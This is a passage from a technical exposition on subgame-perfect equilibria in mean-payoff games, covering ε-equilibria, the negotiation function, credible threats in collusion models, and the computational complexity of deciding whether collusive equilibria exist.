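This again happens because a punishment cannot be undone. If Bob could reopen the game after ending it, he could give Alice −2 per step for ten steps each time she passed, and then give her another turn. The moves between punishments would take three steps and pay nothing, so Alice would average about −1.5 per step by always passing, and she would rather end the game for −1. Bob's mean payoff would be 2 whether or not he carried out any one punishment, so his threat would be credible.

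### Allowing small gains

When a game has no equilibrium, one response is to tolerate small gains from deviating. An ε-SPE is a set of strategies from which no player, after any history, can gain more than ε by deviating. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary SPE.

In Alice and Bob's game, however, every profitable deviation in the three-step argument gains at least 1, so players who do not randomise have no ε-SPE for any ε below 1. They do have one at ε = 1, in which Alice always ends the game and Bob always passes. The only profitable deviation is for Alice to pass for ever, which gains her exactly 1. Brice reports that every mean-payoff game has a smallest ε for which an ε-SPE without randomisation exists. In this game it is 1, the same as the difference between neighbouring outcomes, which is too large to treat as negligible.

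Randomisation helps much more. Solan and Vieille let Alice end the game on every turn, while Bob ends it with probability ε on each of his turns and otherwise passes. If Alice passes for ever, Bob will end the game at some point with probability 1, so she gets −2 and would do better to end it herself. With ε = 0.01 this takes Bob 100 turns on average, but players who count only the long-run average don't mind the wait. Bob's expected payoff on his own turn is

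$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 2+\varepsilon\cdot 1\ =\ 2-\varepsilon .$$

Bob could get 2 by never ending the game, so he gains at most ε by deviating. The strategies are an ε-SPE for every ε between 0 and 1. But ε cannot be zero, since Bob would then never end the game and Alice would pass forever. Solan and Vieille showed that the game has no exact SPE even if the players may randomise, as Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues recount in *Subgame perfection in recursive perfect information games* (2020).

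It is debatable whether Bob's small threat should count as credible. He loses only ε on average over his lottery, but when the result requires him to end the game, he loses a full 1 by doing so and would prefer to ignore the result. Flesch and colleagues therefore define a strong ε-SPE, in which every action that a player takes with positive probability must be within ε of the best available. They prove that Alice and Bob's game has none for any ε below 1/7. The objection matters if Bob can look at the result of the lottery and reconsider. It matters less for a program that draws a random number and acts on it without a further check, although its owner might want to add one.

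Discounting removes the problem in a different way. Kuipers and colleagues note that the discounted game has an exact SPE in which each player ends the game with the same fixed probability on every turn,

$$\frac{1-\beta^2}{\beta(2-\beta)},$$

where β is the discount factor. For β = 0.99 this is about 2%. An exact equilibrium therefore exists at every discount factor close to 1 and disappears only when patience becomes unlimited. It is not an attractive one, however. As β approaches 1, Alice and Bob become equally likely to be the one who ends the game, though both would prefer it to be Alice.

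### Ruling out only finite deviations

Another response is to consider only finite deviations, which are strategies that differ from the planned one after only finitely many histories. A weak SPE is a set of strategies from which no player gains by a finite deviation after any history. Brice notes that if no player gains by deviating at a single history, whichever history it is, then no player gains by any finite deviation, so it is enough to check deviations at a single history.

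In Alice and Bob's game, suppose Alice always ends the game and Bob always passes. Bob gets 2, his highest possible payoff. If Alice passes a finite number of times and then returns to her plan, she still ends the game and gets −1. She could gain only by passing for ever, which is an infinite deviation, so these strategies are a weak SPE. The three-step argument fails at its last step, the only one that uses an infinite deviation.

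This relaxation does not change the set of equilibria when payoffs are discounted. Brice and colleagues note that weak SPEs and SPEs coincide if payoffs are continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future have little effect on the payoffs. Discounted payoffs are continuous in this sense, but mean payoffs are not.

This makes the weak SPE a poor test for questions about collusion. In the alternating price game, two firms that price high no matter what are in a weak SPE, although neither threatens anything. The concept is more useful as a technical tool and as a fallback for games that have no SPE.

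### Which equilibria always exist

The two-player game already shows which guarantees are possible for mean-payoff games in general.

| Type of equilibrium | In Alice and Bob's game | In every mean-payoff game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | exists | exists |
| SPE | none | may not exist |
| Weak SPE | exists | exists |
| ε-SPE without randomisation | only if ε is at least 1 | may not exist for small ε |
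| ε-SPE with randomisation | exists for every ε above 0 | open question |

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2022), in *The Complexity of SPEs in Mean-payoff Games*, cite earlier proofs that Nash equilibria always exist in these games but SPEs may not. *On the existence of weak subgame perfect equilibria* (2016) proves that weak SPEs exist in every game on a finite graph whose payoffs do not depend on any finite opening part of play. This covers all mean-payoff games, and Brice has since found a much shorter proof for them.

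Flesch, Kuipers, Schoenmakers and Vrieze conjectured that every mean-payoff game has a randomised ε-SPE for every ε above 0. Brice lists the conjecture as still open.

The conjecture holds for several families of games in which players receive a payoff when somebody ends the game and 0 if nobody ever does. *Subgame-perfection in free transition games* (Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues, 2013) proves it for games in which the player with the move can end the game or hand the move to anyone else. The paper compares this to a group of friends in which whoever has the task of organising an evening out can do it or pass the task to somebody else. If everyone keeps passing it on, nobody goes out.

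In 2020 Kuipers and colleagues extended the result to every finite graph, as long as the player whose turn it is can always end the game and there are no chance moves. If no ending gives anyone a negative payoff, an exact SPE without randomisation exists, because nobody has a reason to keep the game going forever. Negative payoffs can make a player want to prevent the game from ending, as Alice does, and the other players may then need a threat that they carry out with small probability.

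The layout of the graph determines who can make that threat. Kuipers and colleagues add a third player to Alice and Bob's game, so that neither can pass the move directly to the other. If Alice passes, the third player has to send the move to Bob at least some of the time, so that he has a chance to end the game. Otherwise, nobody could punish Alice for passing. If Bob passes, the third player sends the move to Alice. For such strategies, the players have to remember only the latest deviation and the result of any lottery held since.

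These results do not cover mean-payoff games in general, where players may be able to leave any loop and return to it later, and where the payoff from playing for ever can depend on the route. Brice thinks a proof may be achievable, because the known examples need only slight randomisation, in which players give a tiny probability to an action that punishes anyone who would otherwise deviate for ever.

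A game just outside this class has no ε-SPE for any ε below 1/7, even with randomisation, which is a reason for caution. Flesch and colleagues construct it by changing Alice and Bob's game so that nobody can end it with a single move, and whoever has the move decides who moves next. If from some point on Alice keeps the move for ever, the payoffs are (−1,2), and if Bob does, they are (−2,1). Otherwise both get 0. Bob can now punish Alice only by keeping the move for ever, so he can no longer use a small chance of one drastic action.

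This does not refute the conjecture, because no mean-payoff game can reproduce these payoffs. All three outcomes stay possible after every history, so in a mean-payoff game the players could follow one outcome until their average rewards were close to (−1,2), then another until they were close to (0,0), and so on in ever longer stretches. The averages would never converge, and Flesch and colleagues point out that no play in their game corresponds to this one.

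## An exact test for the plays that credible threats support

Brice and colleagues found a single procedure that determines which plays credible threats can support in any mean-payoff game where players do not randomise, whether or not moves can be undone. It first gives each vertex a figure, the best average reward its owner can secure against hostile opponents. It then calculates how much more the owner could secure if the opponents also refused to accept less than their own figures, raises the figures accordingly, and repeats this until they stop changing. A play is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) exactly when the owner of every vertex it visits receives at least that vertex's final figure.

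According to Brice, Flesch and Predtetchinski published a similar procedure earlier, in 2017, which characterises subgame-perfect equilibria (SPEs) in games with finitely many possible payoffs. Each round requires solving infinitely many auxiliary games, so a computer cannot carry out the procedure directly.

### Requirements and rational punishers

A requirement λ assigns each vertex v a value λ(v), the least mean payoff that the owner of v will accept from a play that passes through v. This value is −∞ if the owner accepts anything and +∞ if no play would satisfy the owner.

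A play is consistent with λ if each player's mean payoff is at least the requirement of every vertex the player controls on the play. Only the highest of these requirements matters for each player, because a player's mean payoff is the same from every point of the play onwards.

Requirements also limit what players can threaten. Suppose that player i deviates and all the others punish it. The punishers' strategies are rational with respect to λ if player i has some strategy such that, after every history the punishers' strategies allow, the resulting play is consistent with λ if everyone follows their strategies from then on. The punishers may hurt player i, and themselves, for a while, but the play that follows must always meet everyone's requirements if player i returns to that strategy.

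The negotiation function takes a requirement λ and returns a new one. For a vertex v that belongs to player i,

$$\mathrm{nego}(\lambda)(v)\;=\;\inf_{\bar\sigma_{-i}\in\lambda\mathrm{Rat}(v)}\ \sup_{\sigma_i}\ \mu_i(\langle\bar\sigma\rangle).$$

Here μ_i is player i's mean payoff from the play that all the strategies together produce. The supremum means that player i chooses its best reply σ_i to the punishers' strategies. The infimum means that the punishers, starting from v, choose strategies that minimise player i's payoff from its best reply. They can choose only from λRat(v), the set of strategies that are rational with respect to λ. If that set is empty, the value is +∞ by convention.

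The function never lowers a requirement, because rational punishers always leave player i a continuation that is consistent with λ, and player i can get at least λ(v) by following it. Higher requirements also lead to higher results, because they leave the punishers fewer strategies.

### One application gives the Nash equilibria

Let λ₀ be the empty requirement, which is −∞ at every vertex. Every play is consistent with λ₀, so every punishment is rational, however much it lowers the punishers' own rewards. Applying the negotiation function to λ₀ therefore gives each vertex its adversarial value.

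Brice and colleagues prove that a play is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is consistent with these adversarial values. If a play gives a player less than the adversarial value of a vertex where that player moves, the player could deviate there and secure more. Conversely, if the play gives every player at least these values, the players can follow it and threaten to punish the first deviator as harshly as possible. The deviator then gets no more than the adversarial value of the vertex where it deviated, and the original play already gave it at least that much.

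In the accommodate-or-fight game without a way back, the adversarial value is 2 for firm 1 at the start and 1 for firm 2 after a breach. Two kinds of play meet these requirements. Firm 1 either stays for ever, which gives average rewards of (2,2), or leaves at some point and firm 2 accommodates, which gives (3,1). Both are Nash outcomes, although the first relies on firm 2's threat to fight, which is not credible.

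### A fixed point gives the credible threats

The second application removes that threat. Firm 2 now requires 1 after a breach, and a war, which it could not leave, would give it 0, so its only rational response is to accommodate. Firm 1 can therefore get 3 by leaving, and its requirement at the start rises from 2 to 3. The play in which firm 1 always stays gives it only 2, so that play is no longer consistent. A third application changes nothing.

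A fixed point of the negotiation function is a requirement that the function leaves unchanged. Every game has a least fixed point, λ\*, which is no higher than any other fixed point at any vertex. The main theorem of Brice and colleagues is that a play in a mean-payoff game is the outcome of an SPE exactly when it is consistent with λ\*. A play consistent with any other fixed point is also consistent with λ\*, so it is an SPE outcome too.

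To prove the first direction, take an SPE and look at all the histories that end at a vertex v. After each of them, the SPE prescribes a continuation that pays the owner of v some amount. Let λ(v) be the infimum of these amounts. Every continuation that the SPE prescribes is then consistent with λ, so the players' strategies are always rational punishments with respect to λ. If nego(λ)(v) were higher than λ(v), then after some history ending at v, the SPE would pay the owner less than nego(λ)(v), although the owner could get at least about that much by deviating. This would contradict the definition of an SPE, so λ is a fixed point. The SPE's play is consistent with λ and therefore with λ\*.

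To prove the other direction, suppose the players follow a play consistent with λ\* until someone deviates. If player i deviates at v, the others switch to the harshest rational punishment from v. This limits player i's average reward to at most nego(λ\*)(v), which equals λ\*(v) because λ\* is a fixed point. The original play gave player i at least that much, so deviating brings no gain. The punishers always plan a continuation consistent with λ\*, and if one of them deviates from it, the others can punish that player in the same way.

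This construction needs two further steps. First, a harshest rational punishment must exist, rather than a series of ever harsher ones that only approach a limit. Brice and colleagues prove that it does in every mean-payoff game. Second, if the punished player moves by mistake to a vertex from which it can secure less, the others must switch to a harsher punishment, or the player could take advantage of the milder one. Each switch lowers the amount to which they hold the player, and there is at most one such amount per vertex, so the switching eventually stops.

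### The test on games with and without an SPE

If firm 2 can now end the war and restore the arrangement, the adversarial values are still 2 for firm 1 at the start and 1 for firm 2 after a breach. Firm 2 can also secure 1 during a war. But fighting for two steps is now a rational punishment with respect to these values, because both firms earn 2 if firm 1 stays afterwards. Firm 1 cannot gain by leaving under this threat, so its requirement stays at 2.

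Firm 2's requirement doesn't rise either. Firm 1 can plan to leave whenever it has the chance, which is rational if it expects firm 2 to accommodate. Firm 2 can then get at most 1. So the adversarial values are already a fixed point, and credible threats support both (2,2) and (3,1).

The same happens in the alternating price game, where the adversarial values are all 1. A permanent price war holds a firm to 1 and is rational because it pays both firms 1. The test therefore accepts every play that pays each firm at least 1, as the folk theorem predicts. In the accommodate-or-fight game without a way back, where the folk theorem fails, the requirements are higher than the adversarial values.

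The table shows the requirements in Alice and Bob's game, which has no SPE. Each figure applies at the player's own vertex.

| Applications | Alice | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | Each can end the game at once |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | If Bob passes, only plays in which Alice ends the game meet both requirements |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Bob will no longer end the game, so Alice can pass for ever |
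| 4 | +∞ | +∞ | No play pays Alice at least 0 and Bob at least 2 |

The least fixed point is +∞ at both vertices, so no play is consistent with it and no SPE exists. Brice and colleagues compute the same sequence for a version in which all of Alice's payoffs are 3 higher. The rows follow the earlier proof by contradiction step by step, but the procedure computes them without anyone having to devise the argument.

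The theorem also covers ε-SPEs, for which the test uses requirements that the negotiation function raises by at most ε at any vertex. The function changes the figures in the second row from −1 and 2 to 0 and 2, so they pass for ε = 1. Brice and colleagues find that no finite requirement passes for ε = 1/2, which agrees with the earlier finding that ε must be at least 1.

### When repetition never ends

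In many games, repeated application reaches the least fixed point after a few rounds. Brice and colleagues give an example with four vertices in a row and a loop at the first that gives both players a reward of 1. The adversarial values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The owner of the second vertex can then demand 1, because it can move to the first vertex, whose owner accepts only plays that give both players 1. Each round raises the requirement of one more vertex in the same way, and all four are 1 after four rounds.

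Other games need infinitely many rounds. In an example from Brice and colleagues, players 1 and 2 can pass the token back and forth forever and earn 2 each. Either of them can also hand the game over permanently to player 3, who always earns 0 and so has no reason to refuse any play. If player 2 hands it over, player 3 can divide the remaining time between a loop that gives players 1 and 2 a reward of 2 each and one that gives them 1 and 0 respectively. If player 1 hands it over, the second loop gives them 0 and 1 instead.

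The first application gives players 1 and 2 a requirement of 1 each. To see what later applications do, suppose that player 2 requires r and hands the game over in order to hurt player 1. If player 3 spends a share x of the time on the loop that pays (1,0), player 2 gets 2(1−x). This must be at least r, so x can be at most 1 − r/2. Player 1 gets 2 − x, which is then at least 1 + r/2. The situation is symmetrical, so each application replaces r by 1 + r/2 for both players. The requirements are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, or

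$$\lambda_n\;=\;2-\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

after n applications. They approach 2 but never reach it.

Stopping when the figures are close to 2 would give a wrong answer. With a requirement of 1.999, the test would accept a play in which player 2 hands the game to player 3, who spends 0.05% of the time on the loop with rewards (1,0). Players 1 and 2 would average 1.9995 and 1.999. No SPE supports this play, because player 2 can get 2.

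The limit is easy to find without repetition, however. A fixed point must satisfy r = 1 + r/2, so r = 2. Brice and colleagues show that something similar works in every mean-payoff game, because the negotiation function is piecewise affine. That is, the space of all requirements can be divided into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region a linear formula with a constant term gives the new requirement at each vertex. A computer can write out all the regions and formulas, solve the linear equations for a fixed point in each region, discard any solution outside its region, and take the least of the rest.

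To show that the function has this form, Brice and colleagues compute it with an auxiliary game between Prover and Challenger. Prover represents the punishers and tries to keep player i's payoff low, while Challenger acts for player i and tries to raise it. Prover proposes a play consistent with λ. Challenger either accepts it or makes player i deviate somewhere along it, after which Prover must propose a new play from there. The value of this game is nego(λ)(v).

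Prover usually has infinitely many plays to propose, so in a second version of the game Prover proposes one edge at a time. This version also records which vertices the token has visited since the last deviation, because Prover's current proposal must meet the requirements of those vertices. The graph of this version is finite, so Challenger has only finitely many strategies that ignore the history, and at least one of them is optimal.

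Prover's best response to any one of Challenger's finitely many strategies is to settle in some part of the graph and divide its time among the loops there. If no further deviations occur, Prover minimises player i's average subject to linear constraints, one for each requirement. This minimum is a piecewise affine function of the requirements. It remains piecewise affine after taking the lowest value over the finitely many parts of the graph and then the highest over Challenger's strategies.

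### A simpler function for finite deviations

For a weak SPE, it is enough to check deviations at a single history. In *The Weak Negotiation Function*, Brice uses this to replace the negotiation function with a much simpler one. For a vertex v that belongs to player i,

$$\mathrm{wnego}(\lambda)(v)\;=\;\max_{vw\in E}\ \inf_{\pi\in\lambda\mathrm{Cons}(w)}\ \mu_i(v\pi).$$

E is the set of edges, and λCons(w) is the set of plays from w that are consistent with λ. Player i picks an edge from v to some vertex w, and then everyone, including player i, follows whichever consistent play from w is worst for player i. Rational punishers don't appear in the formula because player i deviates only once, so the others never have to plan for a second deviation.

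Brice proves that a play is the outcome of a weak SPE exactly when it is consistent with some fixed point of this function. In the accommodate-or-fight game without a way back, the weak function also raises firm 1's requirement to 3, because firm 1 can profit with a single move.

In Alice and Bob's game, the weak function gives the same figures as the negotiation function for the first two applications. It then stops at −1 for Alice and 2 for Bob, because it accounts for only a single pass by Alice. Only the plays in which Alice ends the game meet these requirements.

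The weak function rules out no plays in the alternating price game. A firm's average can be as low as 0, for example if it always prices high while its rival always prices low. One change of price does not alter that average if the firms then return to the same pattern. The least fixed point is therefore 0 at every vertex, and since no play gives a firm an average below 0, every play is the outcome of a weak SPE. This includes plays in which a firm earns 0 for ever, even though it would earn 1 by fighting back.

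Brice notes that the characterisation also applies to discounted payoffs. Weak SPEs and SPEs coincide for these payoffs, so the simpler formula gives an exact test of credible threats between firms that discount the future.

The weak function also gives a short proof that every mean-payoff game has a weak SPE. Brice selects at each vertex an edge that attains the maximum in the formula, and keeps that edge until it no longer does. The play that follows the selected edges meets the requirements in every round, so some play is always acceptable. The requirements therefore cannot rise to +∞, whereas they do under the negotiation function in Alice and Bob's game.

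### What the punishers take for granted

Brice and colleagues explain that rational punishers, as defined, assume the deviating player will eventually follow the strategy they expect of it. This assumption matters for real agents. Brice's newer, equivalent definition makes it clearer, because it requires only that, after every history, the punishers' strategies still allow some play consistent with the requirement, even if the deviating player never chooses that play.

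The same assumption appears in the game between Prover and Challenger. If Challenger stops deviating at some point, Prover's last proposal must give every player at least the payoff it requires. If Challenger deviates infinitely often, only player i's payoff counts, so the punishers may end up with less than they require.

A punisher can lose a lot of reward by punishing. The table gives the punisher's average reward for four credible threats from the earlier examples. "Complies" means the other player follows the plan after deviating, and "secure" is the reward the punisher could get against any opponent.

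| Threat | Other player complies | Other player keeps deviating | Punisher can secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent price war | 1 | at least 1 | 1 |
| One low-price turn after each undercut | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two steps of war, then restoring the arrangement | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Keeping the token for longer after each early pass | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the other firm always prices low, so the punisher alternates between earning 1 and 0. In the third row, firm 1 leaves at every opportunity, and firm 2's rewards repeat the sequence 1, 0, 0. Firm 2 would earn 1 at every step by accommodating, but its strategy is to fight again because firm 1 is supposed to stay next time.

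The last row comes from the game in which Alice and Bob hold or pass a token, and their arrangement pays Alice 1 and Bob 1.5. Brice and colleagues make the length of each punishment in this game grow with the square of the number of steps already played. A punishment that starts after 10 steps lasts about 100 steps, and the next one lasts more than 10,000. If Alice keeps passing early, she loses nothing in the long run, because these punishments hold her average to 1, which the arrangement would have paid her anyway. Bob's average falls to 0.

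None of this contradicts the theorem, because after every history, players in an SPE treat earlier deviations as mistakes that don't predict future play. An exact test for SPEs has to make the same assumption, which is much less plausible for a punisher that can learn from experience and has watched its opponent deviate a hundred times.

To deter firm 1, firm 2 must be prepared to fight every breach, however many there have been. If firm 2 fights only the first k breaches and accommodates the next one, firm 1 can leave k + 1 times and then earn 3 per step for ever. Its mean payoff is then 3, more than the 2 it would get by staying.

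A stricter test could require that a threat never leave the punisher with less than it could secure. In the alternating price game this requirement excludes nothing, because a permanent price war meets it and supports every play that an SPE can support. In the accommodate-or-fight game with a way back, it excludes (2,2). If firm 1 leaves at every opportunity, firm 2 can average 1 only by eventually accommodating, which gives firm 1 its 3. In the token game it excludes only some plays. If Alice always passes at once, Bob can keep the token for at most half of all steps without averaging less than 1, and Alice then averages at least 1.5. An arrangement that gives her less than 1.5 therefore depends on Bob believing that she will stop deviating.

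## Deciding whether a game has a collusive equilibrium

A competition authority that wants to know whether tacit collusion is possible under a market's rules could describe the market as a graph and choose a profit that firms would not reach by competing. A computer could then check whether some subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) gives every firm at least that much. Computer scientists call this the threshold problem. The input is a mean-payoff game with a starting vertex, and a lower bound x_i and an upper bound y_i for each player i. The answer is yes if some SPE gives every player a mean payoff within its bounds.

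The alternating price game has a collusive equilibrium if each firm is required to average at least 2.5, because each averages 3 when prices stay high permanently. If the requirement is 3.5 each, there is no such equilibrium, because the firms never earn more than 6 in total. The authority can use the upper bounds to account for third parties such as the buyers. It can add the buyers as a player who owns no vertex, with their savings as rewards, and look for an SPE that leaves them with no more than a given amount.

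A computer cannot try every strategy, since there are infinitely many and some need infinite memory. The negotiation function avoids this by reducing the problem to one number per vertex.

### From doubly exponential time to short certificates

Brice and colleagues proved in 2021 that the threshold problem is decidable, which means some program always stops with the right answer. Their first program writes out the whole negotiation function by going through Challenger's strategies in the Prover-Challenger game, where each position records the set of vertices visited since the last deviation. A graph with 20 vertices has about a million such sets, and Challenger can have more than 2^1,000,000 strategies. The worst-case running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

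In 2022 they showed that the problem is NP-complete. According to Brice, a 2026 article in the *Journal of the ACM* combines this result with the same result for parity games, in which the vertices visited infinitely often determine whether each player wins.

A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, even if the certificate is hard to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time program for any one of them would yield polynomial-time programs for every problem in NP.

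Most theorists believe that no such program exists, but nobody has proved it. A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, held that satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's models disproved it in October 2026, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. NP-completeness is therefore good evidence against a polynomial-time program for the threshold problem, but it does not imply that the worst cases take exponential time.

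### What the certificate contains

A certificate for a yes answer consists of a requirement, a play that meets it, and a proof that the requirement is a fixed point of the negotiation function.

The requirement must be short enough to write down. Brice and colleagues show that the fixed points fill finitely many flat-sided regions. A region may have an enormous number of sides, but a short inequality describes each side. The least fixed point is a corner of such a region, so it solves a system of short linear equations, and its values need only polynomially many digits.

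A play is infinite and may follow no regular pattern, so the certificate lists only the vertices the play visits, those it visits infinitely often, and the share of time it spends on each loop. If the running averages never settle, the certificate needs a separate list of shares for each player. For the play that pays firm A 11/3 and firm B 1 in the alternating price game, the shares are two thirds for the loop where A prices low and B prices high, and one third for the loop where both price high. A program can confirm in polynomial time that the loops connect and that the averages meet the bounds and the requirements.

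The proof that the requirement is a fixed point has to describe punishments, and that description is the hardest part to keep short. In the game where Alice and Bob hold or pass a token, the punishments must grow without limit, so no finite table can list them. Brice and colleagues found that only their length has to vary. A punishment can always follow a path to some loop, repeat that loop, and then continue with a play that satisfies everyone. The number of repetitions is the square of the number of steps played so far. The certificate needs one of these patterns for each vertex from which the punishers may have to start.

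A program checks the patterns by working out how much the punished player could earn against them. It builds a new graph of that player's options, with at most 3n² + 2n + 1 vertices if the original game has n. For the alternating price game this is 57. The player may eventually accept the play on offer, and its payoff is then obvious. It may keep deviating before the punishing loop ends, in which case a standard algorithm by Richard Karp finds the loop with the best average. Or it may wait out the punishment and deviate again, infinitely often. Each new punishment then lasts so much longer than everything before it that the player's average cannot exceed the punishing loop's average payoff. If none of these options gives the player more than the requirement, the certificate is valid.

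Any play that is consistent with a fixed point is an SPE outcome, so the requirement need not be the least fixed point to show that a collusive SPE exists. To show that a market has no collusive SPE, one has to show that no fixed point is consistent with a collusive play, and nobody knows a short certificate for that. An authority can therefore verify a proposed collusion scheme much more easily than a claim that a market is safe from collusion.

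### Why the problem is hard

A satisfiability problem consists of a formula such as

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

Each bracket is a clause, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Here x must be false and y true. Brice and colleagues convert any such formula into a game with one player for each variable and one extra player. The extra player can earn 1 in an SPE exactly when the formula has a solution.

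In a version with simple rewards, the extra player is the organiser of a scheme and the others are firms. The organiser cycles through the clauses in order and picks one item from each. If it picks "x", firm x earns 0 on that step. If it picks "not x", firm x can shut the scheme down for good. On all other steps everyone earns 1. After a shutdown, the firms still earn 1 per step but the organiser earns nothing.

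A firm that regularly bears costs averages less than 1, so it will shut the scheme down if it ever gets an opportunity to leave. To keep the scheme going, the organiser must therefore keep the firms that bear costs separate from those that get opportunities to leave. This division gives a solution of the formula in which the variables of the cost-bearing firms are true.

For the formula above, the organiser can impose the cost of the first clause on firm y and pick "not x" in the other two. Firm y then loses one reward in every six steps and averages 5/6, but it never gets an opportunity to leave. If the clause "(x or not y)" is added, the formula has no solution. The organiser must then either impose costs on firm x, which has opportunities to leave, or give firm y, which bears costs, an opportunity to leave, so no equilibrium sustains the scheme.

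The argument requires only that a firm gain by one deviation from the agreed play, so it also applies to Nash equilibria. The threshold problem is therefore hard even if threats need not be credible. The difficulty is in choosing which vertices to visit, because each visit gives some firm a chance to deviate, and the play must then give that firm a high enough average reward to stay.

Brice and colleagues also show that deciding whether a game has any SPE is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even without bounds on the payoffs. Their proof combines the formula's game with Alice and Bob's game, which has no SPE. The move that Bob used to end the game now leads into the formula's game. If the formula has no solution, this move gives Bob a payoff of 1 as before, and the contradiction that rules out an SPE remains. If the formula has a solution, an SPE of its game can give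 Bob a payoff of 0 instead. He then has no reason to make the move, so both players can pass for ever in equilibrium.

### Markets where the problem is easy

The hardness proof uses as many firms as the formula has variables, so it does not show that the problem is hard for two or three firms. Even with many firms, hard cases arise only if a firm's adversarial value differs between vertices. The alternating price game has no such cases, because each firm's adversarial value is the same at every vertex.

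A single linear programme can decide such cases. A linear programme is a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Suppose that the firms can get from every vertex to every other, and that permanent competition is an SPE that pays each firm i its adversarial value v_i from every vertex. Let f(e) be the share of time that a play spends on edge e. A collusive SPE that pays each firm at least x_i exists exactly when some non-negative shares satisfy

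$$\sum_{e\ \text{into}\ v} f(e)=\sum_{e\ \text{out of}\ v} f(e)\ \text{ for every } v,\qquad \sum_e f(e)=1,\qquad \sum_e f(e)\,r_i(e)\ \ge\ \max(x_i,v_i)\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The first condition requires a play to enter and leave each vertex equally often. Whenever the shares exist, the threat of permanent competition supports the corresponding play. If two firms take turns choosing among 100 prices, the graph has 200 vertices and 20,000 edges, a routine size for a linear programme.

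Adding firms quickly enlarges the graph, because each vertex must record every rival's price. Ten firms that take turns choosing among 15 prices need about 380 billion vertices. Even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph would be of little use on a graph that large.

### What every equilibrium guarantees

An authority may prefer to know whether buyers are sure to receive some minimum. It could check whether every SPE gives them that much, but if the game has no SPE, this is vacuously true and guarantees buyers nothing. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard therefore replaced SPEs with ε-SPEs, with ε large enough that they exist. The natural choice is the smallest such ε, because it makes the players as rational as the game permits.

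Brice reports that this guarantee problem is complete for P^NP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program could solve if it received instant answers to questions in NP. The smallest ε has only polynomially many digits, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval and asking each time whether an ε-SPE exists. It then asks whether some ε-SPE at that value leaves the buyers at or below the threshold. Each question is an instance of the threshold problem for ε-SPEs, which Brice and colleagues proved is NP-complete too.

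A guarantee of this kind can be worthless when the smallest ε is large. In Alice and Bob's game, the smallest ε is 1. Both players can then plan always to pass, since Bob would gain only 1 by ending the game, and Bob gets 0. Bob can also plan always to end the game while Alice always passes, since she would gain only 1 by ending it herself, and she gets −2. Alice and Bob are therefore guaranteed only −2 and 0, the lowest payoffs they can receive. In the alternating price game, where ε is 0, buyers who benefit only from low prices are also guaranteed nothing, since permanent high prices are an SPE.

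A weak SPE, which rules out only finite deviations, always exists, but Brice proves that the threshold problem is still NP-complete. The satisfiability argument carries over because a firm can end the scheme with a single move. The certificate is simpler because the punished player deviates only once. For each edge that a player could take, it gives one acceptable play in which that player's payoff is no more than its requirement.

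### A fast algorithm for the adversarial values

To find a firm's adversarial value, one can merge all the other players into a single opponent whose only aim is to lower that firm's long-run average reward. This gives a two-player zero-sum mean-payoff game.

*Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) still listed these games among the simplest combinatorial problems that belong to both NP and co-NP but have no known polynomial-time algorithm, a status they had held for decades. Belonging to both classes means that yes and no answers both have short certificates. Each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current vertex, and a program can compute the best reply to such a strategy in polynomial time. The firm's strategy can therefore be used to prove that the firm can secure a given average, and the opponent's strategy to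 prove that the firm cannot secure more.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games in early October 2026. For an input of L bits, the algorithm for mean-payoff games takes time 2 to a power proportional to (log L)², which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm also covers stochastic games, in which chance makes some of the moves. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives a common method for these games, based on finding fixed points of functions that never increase the distance between two points.

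*Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* explains why policy iteration, a much older method, works well in practice. The method starts with some strategy and keeps switching to edges that improve it. In the analysis, an adversary chooses the graph and the rewards, and small random errors then change each reward. The expected running time of a variant of policy iteration is polynomial in the size of the graph, although the bound worsens as the errors shrink. This guarantee suits real markets fairly well because their profit figures are estimates.

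In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm that solves games with k random vertices in N^O(2^k) operations, where N is the number of vertices and edges plus 2. With no random vertices, the bound is a fixed power of N, which settles the old question of whether ordinary mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. The number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

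Their algorithm begins with discounted rewards. It keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees, so the true value lies between the two figures. Each round improves the strategies and at least halves the largest gap between the figures. Because the possible gaps in a given game fall into polynomially many narrow ranges of size, this halving brings the gap to zero after polynomially many rounds. The algorithm then chooses a discount factor so close to 1 that strategies optimal for it are also optimal for the mean payoff. It handles random vertices by removing them one at a time, and each removal roughly squares the bound on the running time.

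*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic zero-sum games with perfect information and mentions no limit on the number of random vertices.

Policy iteration is still the better choice in practice, because one subroutine in Lu and colleagues' algorithm has a bound that grows with at least the 60th power of the number of vertices. Even for the four vertices of the alternating price game, 4^60 is more than 10^36.

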